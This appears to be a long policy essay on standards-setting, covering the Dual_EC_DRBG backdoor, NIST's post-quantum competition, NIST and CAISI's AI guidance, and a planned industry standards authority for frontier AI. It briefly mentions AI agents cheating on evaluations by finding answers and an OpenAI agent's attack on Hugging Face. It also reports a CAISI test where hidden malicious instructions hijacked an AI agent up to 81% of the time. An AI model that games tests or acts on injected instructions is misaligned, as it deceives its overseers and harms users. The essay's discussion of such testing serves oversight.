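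Suppose these were ordinary numbers, with Q equal to 7, P equal to 35 and a state of 4. The output would be 28 and the next state 140. An attacker who sees the 28 and knows that P is five times Q can multiply 28 by 5 to get the next state, and from that calculate everything the generator will produce from then on.

With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the 5 by dividing 35 by 7. But P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which it is easy to multiply a point by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover that number with today's computers. Whoever chooses the constants can pick Q, multiply it by a secret number and publish the result as P, and both points will look random to everyone else.

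The real generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to guess them. A laptop can quickly check all 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities. Each further dropped bit would have doubled the work, and dropping enough of them would have made the attack impractical.

The designers could easily have ruled out the danger by deriving P and Q from a published starting value with a one-way calculation, which would have shown that nobody had picked them to fit a secret number.

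### From the NSA to three standards bodies

Much of what outsiders know about the generator's history comes from seven experts who reviewed it in 2014, including Ron Rivest of MIT, Edward Felten of Princeton and the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel. Their individual reports are in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, NIST's outside advisory board.

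The NSA first took its generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, to X9, a committee that writes financial standards under the rules of ANSI, the US national standards body. X9 added it to a draft in 2003 and sent the draft to ISO and IEC that August. ISO and IEC published their standard in 2005, two years before X9 finished its own. NIST, which was working on X9's draft alongside the NSA, published its version in SP 800-90 in 2006. All three standards drew on the same text, so the later approvals were weaker evidence of the generator's quality than they seemed.

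Several people noticed the problem early. In October 2004, NIST staff asked where P and Q had come from and heard that the NSA had said not to discuss it. In January 2005, two cryptographers applied for a patent that described how someone could choose the constants to keep an "escrow key", and how to prevent this. Researchers also showed in 2006 that the output was slightly biased, which alone should have disqualified the generator. Dropping more bits would have fixed the bias and also blocked an attack using the escrow key. The NSA argued that no fix was necessary, and NIST agreed.

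NIST kept the generator partly because the US Defense Department was already using it. NIST let users generate their own constants, but the standard recommended the original ones, and a product had to include those to get NIST's validation. NIST knew of nobody who had asked to validate different constants. More than 50 validated products included the generator, and some versions of RSA's widely used BSAFE software library used it by default.

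In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG at a major cryptography conference. They didn't claim that the NSA had used it. Bruce Schneier wrote about their finding in Wired. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. The lack of evidence was weak reassurance, because anyone who knew the numbers was unlikely to tell NIST.

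The generator remained in the standard for six more years. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to influence standards and insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened the standard for comment. In April 2014 it removed the generator from the revised draft.

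NIST could act this quickly in 2013 because it didn't need a ballot. It could have done the same in 2007.

### What the reviewers found

The seven reviewers differed over the NSA's intentions. Felten thought it highly likely that the agency had built a trapdoor, and Rivest thought it almost certain. Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign of deliberate sabotage, though he criticised the secrecy. Nobody has published the secret number, so the evidence for a trapdoor consists of the leaked documents, the NSA's silence about the constants and its resistance to a fix that would have closed the trapdoor.

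The panel's reviewers were more united about NIST. Felten wrote that it had "deferred extensively to NSA" and had failed to exercise independent judgement. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, so its staff concentrated on the generators they understood. Preneel called NIST negligent but couldn't tell whether it had been complicit, because the reviewers hadn't seen the original documents. Some of these were still awaiting clearance by the NSA, and the agency sent nobody to the panel's main meeting.

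NIST staff admitted to the panel that they had asked whether they thought Dual_EC_DRBG had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015), an insider, attributes the mistake to reliance on the NSA, a closed group of editors who played down outside criticism, a champion for the generator among those editors, and poor record-keeping.

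### Why one agency produced both

| | AES | Dual_EC_DRBG |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Two Belgians, against 14 other entries | The NSA |
| Early drafts | Public | Mostly inside X9, which charges for its standards |
| Reasons for the design | Published with the entry | Secret for P and Q |
| Who gained from finding a flaw | Every rival team | No competitor |
| What a serious flaw led to | Elimination | A warning and an optional alternative |
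| NIST's expertise | Strong | No specialist |

Public comment alone can't explain the difference between AES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Critics found both of Dual_EC_DRBG's main flaws while the standards bodies were still working, and NIST heard about them. But the burden of proof was wrongly on the critics, who had to persuade NIST to remove the algorithm, whereas each AES team had to persuade everyone that its cipher should be included.

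Competition also mattered. NIST would choose only one cipher for AES, so a doubt about one candidate was a reason to choose another. The NSA's generator was much slower than the other three in SP 800-90 and would have struggled in a contest, but it didn't have to beat them because the standard had room for all four. A committee willing to include everyone's proposal will often accept one that seems harmless, especially if a determined member wants it.

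NIST's lack of expertise was less of a problem for AES because the competition brought in cryptographers from around the world, who worked for free. NIST couldn't get the same help with a proposal that attracted little attention. Preneel warned that NIST was publishing so many documents that outside researchers no longer had time to check them all.

A similar contest could help with frontier AI. NIST could invite teams to submit tests of whether a model helps a novice build a biological weapon, and let each team try to show that the others' tests give wrong results. Limited access to models and the need for secrecy would still be obstacles. A broken cipher is also easier to recognise than a bad safety test, since anyone can check the mathematics.

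### What NIST changed

In its reply to the review, NIST (2015) promised to disclose all comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It planned to use competitions where experts hadn't agreed on the best approach, and to release its analyses of algorithms. It also put another $6 million into its cryptographic work and created a right of appeal, though only over procedure, as at IEEE.

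Kelsey adds that NIST would name NSA staff as authors when they had helped write a document. Previously, it had sometimes named them only in the acknowledgements. NIST would consider algorithms from the NSA, such as Simon and Speck, only after public review. It set out the final procedure in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment (NIST, 2016).

These rules would have made Dual_EC_DRBG harder to standardize, because outsiders could have seen who wrote it and how NIST answered objections. But Kelsey himself doubted that the rules were enough without more independent experts and a change of culture. Rivest had suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers. Officials have since told CyberScoop that staff losses slowed NIST's work in a related area, clearing its queue of products awaiting validation.

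The NSA also kept its formal role. Under a 1989 agreement, either NIST or the NSA could take a dispute as far as the President, and NIST could not act on the issue until it was resolved. The 2010 version dropped that clause, but a joint group with equal numbers from each agency still had to review security techniques before NIST made them public. NIST said in 2015 that it was revising the agreement.

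### The post-quantum competition

NIST's largest competition since AES is for cryptography that can resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet traffic. NIST called for replacements in December 2016 and accepted 69 candidates a year later. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017, since updated) lists six public conferences between 2018 and 2025. NIST announced its first four choices in July 2022 and published three finished standards in August 2024, more than seven and a half years after the call.

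As with AES, public attacks eliminated candidates that had looked sound. In 2022 one researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later two others broke SIKE in about an hour, shortly after NIST had advanced it to a further round. SIKE had survived more than four years of scrutiny, which suggests that even a good competition can only give attackers time and a reason to look for flaws, and can't guarantee that a design is secure.

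AI can now help find attacks on cryptographic algorithms. HAWK, a candidate in a later contest for digital signatures, had passed two rounds of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had developed the attack in about 60 hours. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the estimated work of breaking one version of HAWK from 2^150 operations to 2^108, a factor of about four trillion, although 2^108 is still far too many to carry out. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement, as qtonicquantum reports, but Anthropic had shown them the attack in June.

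### The lattice results of November 2026

The first hard test of the finished standards came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published results about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding certain points in it. NIST's two main standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra structure. This structure makes the schemes faster and their keys smaller, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

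Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. Its running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem, n, than experts had expected. As a rough illustration that ignores constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would increase the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512 for an exponential attack, but only from 2^64 to 2^81 for an attack that needs n^(log₂ n) steps.

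The constants are enormous. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the view of outside cryptographers, several of whom had received the results two weeks earlier. It estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of NIST's standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more components, so the illustration above doesn't describe them directly. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and its other results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

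The group, CIRG, recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because quantum computers could break today's systems much more easily. But it expects the new attack to improve, and it strongly recommended that NIST standardise more systems based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. Its confidence fits the outside assessment of the current standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST gave no technical details. After Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST should show its reasoning as well as its conclusion, and until it does, CIRG's published estimate is the better evidence.

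The results also expose a weakness in NIST's choices. Both main standards depend on lattices, and the non-lattice backup for exchanging keys is still unfinished, as Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out. NIST does have a finished non-lattice standard for signatures. Critics had already warned about structured lattices. On the cr.yp.to blog in June 2026, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein argued that no expert would now rely on ideal lattices, which are closely related to those NIST chose but even more structured, as the foundation of security. In 2014, Rivest had recommended that NIST have a well-studied alternative ready for every purpose.

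NIST has been less open about a second set of discoveries. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government bodies said AI companies had privately disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use. They said the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but didn't say which systems were affected (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). NIST is responsible for most of the civilian standards, but Soghoian found the NSA a more useful source of technical information than NIST. NIST had approved its transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), only on 21 October, and now says it will bring the dates forward.

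Some secrecy is sensible while people replace a vulnerable system. But Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has stopped the AI companies' cryptography research and wants a "first look" at future findings. People came to trust AES because anyone who broke a candidate could publish the attack. If AI models are now the best attackers and the NSA sees their results first, NIST could run another open competition and choose a winner without knowing about a weakness the NSA has already seen.

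## NIST and CAISI on frontier AI

NIST develops its AI guidance, all of which is voluntary, through the same open process it uses for ciphers. It also houses CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models before their release, something no committee at ISO, IEEE or CEN-CENELEC can do.

### The 2023 framework and what followed it

NIST finished its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after asking the public for ideas in July 2021 and publishing two drafts in 2022. The framework divides a developer's work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility for risk), map (work out whom the system could affect), measure (test the system) and manage (decide which problems to deal with first). It lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the same gap as in ISO/IEC 42001.

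President Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave NIST 270 days to produce several more documents. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) reports that NIST met the deadline and that all the guidance was voluntary. The main document was a generative AI profile, which applies the framework to systems such as chatbots. It lists 12 risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons, and more than 200 suggested actions. The profile describes what developers can test for but does not specify what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

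AI 800-1, on the misuse of powerful models, is the closest NIST has come to a frontier safety standard. Under the draft, developers should predict how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, test it and release it only once the risk is under control, but each developer decides how much risk to accept. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before President Trump took office. NIST's list of CAISI announcements shows no final version.

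| Document | Timeline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | July 2021 to January 2023 | Final |
| Generative AI profile | October 2023 to July 2024 | Final |
| AI 800-1, on misuse | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 | Draft |
| AI 800-2, on benchmark tests | Comments closed in March 2026 | Draft |
| AI 200-2, on designing evaluations | Comments closed in October 2026 | Draft |
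| SP 2400-102, on attacks on AI agents | Comments close on 18 December 2026 | Draft |
| SP 2400-801, on uplift | Comments close in February 2027 | Draft |

None of these documents sets a measurable minimum for a model.

### From managing risk to measuring it

NIST's work in 2026 has concentrated on how to test models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, which covers tests that a computer can run and score by itself. AI 200-2 instead gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations rather than relying on a standard test, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This method suits a hospital choosing software, but it is less useful for frontier safety, where a regulator needs to compare different developers' results.

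The newest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is more relevant. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.) Uplift is the extent to which a model helps people do something they would otherwise find harder or impossible. Suppose an evaluator asks 200 novices with internet access to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, and gives half of them a model as well. If 30 of the 100 with the model succeed and 20 of the 100 without it do, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Uplift is better evidence of danger than a model's score on a biology exam, because it measures what people can do with the model.

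With groups of that size, however, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about –2 to 22 points. Two developers with the same result could therefore report it differently, one as no statistically significant effect and the other as a 50% increase. AI 800-3, which CAISI published earlier in 2026, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. A pass mark for uplift would also need to specify the number of participants and the acceptable margin of error. Recruiting enough people also takes time, and the developer may have a new model by the end of the study.

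NIST has begun to support tests of AI models as well as guidance on testing. In July it launched a platform that will grade models on data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), so developers can't train their models on the questions. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, so someone independent should check the benchmark before a law relies on it.

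CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It is a programme of work, not a standard, and covers the security, identity and interoperability of agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. A related draft, SP 2400-102, classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them. NIST (2026) says it is meant to inform later standards by providing a common vocabulary. The draft doesn't specify how many attacks an agent must withstand.

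An earlier experiment shows how hard it would be to choose that number. In January 2025, the centre's staff tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hiding malicious instructions in the material it read. The strongest attack already in the test set worked 11% of the time. After expert testers wrote new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time. The agent would have met a standard of resisting 85% of attacks on the old test but fallen far short of it on the new one.

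### Zero drafts

NIST doesn't expect to turn all this guidance into standards itself. In 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", texts for formal standards bodies to use as a starting point. NIST collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, writes as complete a draft as it can and hands it to a standards body, whose members may change any of it. One of the first topics was AI testing, for which NIST published an outline in July 2025.

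*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes the plan behind this choice. In 2024 NIST listed testing and incident response among the subjects ready for standards work, and methods for explaining how a model reaches its answers among those that needed more scientific research.

The project lets a graduate student influence an international standard without joining a committee for three years. It could also save a committee much of its drafting time, as the British government's code did for ETSI. But a zero draft has no status of its own. ISO and IEC would still put it through their usual votes, and other countries could reject it, as they rejected the NSA's ciphers. A zero draft on frontier models would also be only as strict as NIST's existing guidance, unless NIST proposed a limit it hasn't yet put in its own documents.

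### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. The following August, the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In late 2024, it published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", as quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "super intelligence", CAISI officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order also caused a rush to rename things at other agencies, as Dinner (2026) describes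 at NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*.

The changes in CAISI's mission matter more than the change in its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for national security risks, assesses foreign models and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of human control isn't listed, though "such as" leaves room for it. The EU's Code of Practice includes it among the four risks that companies must always consider.

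CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure US dominance of international standards. These duties make it harder for other countries to accept its rules as neutral. If CAISI told ISO or the EU that a proposed safety test was too strict, other countries would have to consider whether it was giving a technical opinion or protecting US interests.

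In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie argued that the center's core mission had survived under a new name. CAISI's testing work supports this view, since it kept the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added others, but the evidence is weaker for guidance because the draft on misuse appears to have stalled.

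### What early access reveals

On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect its new instructions, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which reprints the government's announcement. The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

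CAISI's evidence is valuable because it can test versions of models without safeguards. For example, if a public model refuses 95 of 100 questions about making a nerve agent, an outside tester can report that it rarely helps, but can't tell whether it is capable of answering them. If a version without safeguards answers 80 of them correctly, the public is relying almost entirely on the refusals, and anyone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards could get the information. A committee at ISO or IEEE would normally learn this only if the developer chose to share it.

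Testing before release also produces results while the developer can still act on them. A centre that tests several companies' models by the same method can see whether a risk that one company rates "high" would be rated "medium" by another, which a company testing only its own models cannot do.

But much of this evidence is not public. CAISI's published assessments in 2026 include those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Anyone can download all three, so CAISI didn't need their developers' permission. The public knows far less about its tests of American models. CAISI's access to those models depends on each company's discretion, comes with a non-disclosure agreement and has to be arranged again for every release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. One of its three authors, Elham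 Tabassi, used to be NIST's chief AI adviser.

NIST's staff can therefore learn from a confidential test that a threshold is too lenient, but may be unable to show the evidence to people commenting on a draft. CAISI could publish its methods and a summary of results across several unnamed models, which would let outsiders check some of the evidence without exposing a company's secrets. A new agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing data without revealing it, may also help.

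### Whether NIST could lead

NIST has practical advantages over the formal standards bodies. Its documents are free to read and to comment on. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, drew on new research into how reliably AI agents perform. To comment at ISO, the researchers would first have had to join a national committee. Unlike most standards committees, CAISI can also count on staff who run tests themselves and have written about how AI agents cheat on them, for example by finding the answers instead of solving the problem.

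NIST can also work quickly. Its generative AI profile took nine months, while JTC 21's first standard took more than three years. A workshop on AI incidents drew more than 400 people on 14 May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report less than six months later. In the autumn, after the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, CAISI published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The misuse draft is a reason not to generalise from these cases, though. NIST seems to work quickly when it has a deadline or the administration wants the result.

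Five leading developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models, which suggests that companies trust it. They may do so partly because it can't punish them. The same agreements might be harder to get if a bad result could block a release, so they are weak evidence that companies would accept binding limits from NIST.

CAISI's budget is also very small for the job. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. Federal Budget IQ notes that the law's accompanying instructions provide "up to" $10 million, which makes that figure a ceiling. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the whole sum would pay for 40 people, leaving nothing for computers. A government loan raised the total to about $15 million, but the think tank IFP estimates that even a limited version of the centre, able to run basic evaluations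 and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the budget to $100 million.

NIST as a whole depends on politics in the same way. MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration asked for a $325 million cut to the agency for fiscal 2026. Congress refused and gave it $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Congress can therefore give NIST's budget some protection against a hostile president, but it can't easily protect the content of guidance or keep experienced people in charge. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, left in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's own director took over temporarily. A Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Even so, a developer negotiating a two-year testing programme would have reason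 to wonder who would run it. A U.S. House bill would write the centre into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which would make it harder for a Commerce secretary to remake the centre alone.

The White House can also bypass NIST's open procedure, with its free drafts and published comments, by writing the government's most important tests elsewhere. In August 2026 it finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack, but didn't immediately say what it would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished in September. Only the questions in a hacking test need to be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier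 AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to accept such results on faith in institutions.

### How NIST's guidance gains force

NIST can't require a company to follow its AI guidance, but other institutions can. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. A developer that did badly in these evaluations could lose government customers without breaking any law. NIST's work also spreads through other governments' testing institutes. After CAISI hosted several of them in San Diego in December 2025, the group published a list of good practices for automated evaluations, and NIST says the early consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts.

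State law can make a NIST document matter in court. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI intended to encourage self-harm or crime, among other things. A company sued by the state's attorney general has a defence if it discovered the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework.

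The company would probably show the court its risk policies, test records and incident response plans, and match them to the profile's suggested actions. The attorney general might reply that the company had skipped the most important actions. NIST intended organisations to choose the actions that suit them, so the court would have to decide how much of a voluntary list amounts to substantial compliance. A company could win this argument without showing that its chatbot met any particular safety level.

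Because the Texas law refers to the latest version, NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote by the state legislature. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. A similar edit to the profile would narrow what a company in Texas had to consider. If NIST instead added a measurable limit on how much a model can help with biological weapons, companies relying on the profile for their defence would have a legal reason to meet it.

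## The standards authority planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to write common safety standards for frontier AI themselves, through an organisation tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They could give it far more money than CAISI has, and the expertise that most standards committees lack. But they have a financial interest in every rule it would write, and under the current plan no government would supervise it.

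Nobody had reported a launch by 6 December 2026, and most public information about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

### How a public proposal became a private plan

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as "frontier". Developers would share those models with the body up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.

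That last step would create a performance requirement with real force, which no body in the earlier sections has done for frontier models. But the longest pre-launch testing period in the proposal is only 30 days, and the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most tests. Even a developer that allowed the full 30 days would have almost no time to fix a fault before its launch date.

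Hassabis had a practical reason to want fixed rules. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The White House considered a version of the plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee the new body. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly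 opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

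### What the authority would do

The authority would set standards for third-party tests before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. It would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. This could be useful even without a pass mark. For example, two developers might both promise to let outsiders test their models, but one gives the testers a month and full access while the other gives them three days with the public version. A common standard could show that the second promise is worth much less.

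The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构* (2026). Names under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded the independent evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but Christiano's roles illustrate how few experts have no tie to a developer or the government. The working group hadn't contacted everyone on its list, so none of these names is certain.

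The working group is still deciding whether the authority should test models itself. Some of its members think CAISI has too few resources and want the authority to add to the tests CAISI already runs, but they haven't settled how the two would divide the work. Membership and enforcement are also undecided. Enforcement is the most important gap, since no report describes what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

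### FINRA and the features the plan leaves out

The companies are modelling their authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join.

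| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Reported plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary, then compulsory for the US market | Undecided |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | No details reported |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry | Majority independent | No details reported |
| Government supervision | SEC approves its rules and hears appeals | Federal | None |
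| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | No US release for a model that fails, once tests are compulsory | No details reported |
| Own inspections | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, but a developer that left the authority could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on membership. The authority would therefore have the least power over a company when that company most wanted to ignore it.

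Congress couldn't solve this by giving the authority FINRA's powers without government oversight. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the Constitution limits how far a private organisation can exercise government power on its own. The same objection would apply if a private authority could keep a model off the US market.

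FINRA's record is also mixed. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label.

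Fines would work even less well on a frontier developer. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, a record at the time. If a developer expected a new model to bring in $50 million a day, a $57 million fine would cost it little more than one day's sales, while a month's delay to fix a safety fault would cost it $1.5 billion. The authority would need to set fines far above FINRA's or have the power to stop a release.

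### The case for letting the companies do it

The companies' expertise is hard to replace because their staff have run more tests on frontier models than anyone else and know which safeguards failed. The companies can also pay for testing. Hassabis argued that large-scale testing needs substantial funding for computing power and world-class staff, which CAISI's small budget couldn't cover.

A private authority could also move faster than ISO, whose committees may go five years without reviewing a standard. Hassabis suggested updating the tests every quarter and dropping those that had become too easy.

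Agreement among the leading companies would also be valuable in itself. A developer that delays a risky model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to release even if all would prefer to wait. A common rule removes much of that pressure, but only among the companies that follow it.

Many prominent people welcomed the proposal in July. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Elon Musk called it a good starting point, and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and a frequent opponent of regulation, preferred it to direct government control. But they were reacting to a body under federal oversight that could eventually keep models off the market, so their support does not necessarily extend to a private body that may lack that power.

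Amodei went further than Hassabis. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he prefers a government agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release from the agency's first day. At least one of the three founding companies has therefore asked for a stricter system than the one it is now helping to build.

### The case against

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but questioned who writes them and whose interests they protect.

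Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have particular reason to worry that they might have to follow rules written by their competitors. The working group doesn't expect Meta and many of these developers to be part of the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models are capable enough.

If the authority required every developer to be able to shut down a dangerous model within an hour, it would exclude all open-weight models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. There is a safety argument for such a rule, but it would also remove some of the founders' cheapest competitors. Outsiders could not judge whether safety or reducing competition had mattered more unless the authority published its evidence.

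Other critics expect the rules to be too weak. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner called self-regulation "not viable" because of conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who wrote the EU code's safety chapter, understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. The September plan gives auditors a role but has no reported date or mechanism for making anything compulsory.

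Gomez's complaint and Henein's are compatible, because the rules could be too hard in some areas and too soft in others. The founders could be strict about whatever their rivals find expensive and lenient about what they find difficult themselves.

The companies already have the Frontier Model Forum, which lists identifying best practices and supporting standards among its main tasks. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that new organisations don't necessarily solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public concern. To avoid the same criticism, the authority would need a power that the Forum lacks.

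### Separating the money from the rules

In July, when a federally supervised body still looked likely, the Council on Foreign Relations recommended separating three jobs: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building the shared testing tools, and carrying out the evaluations. It said companies could pay for the tools, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, but no industry money should fund the specifications.

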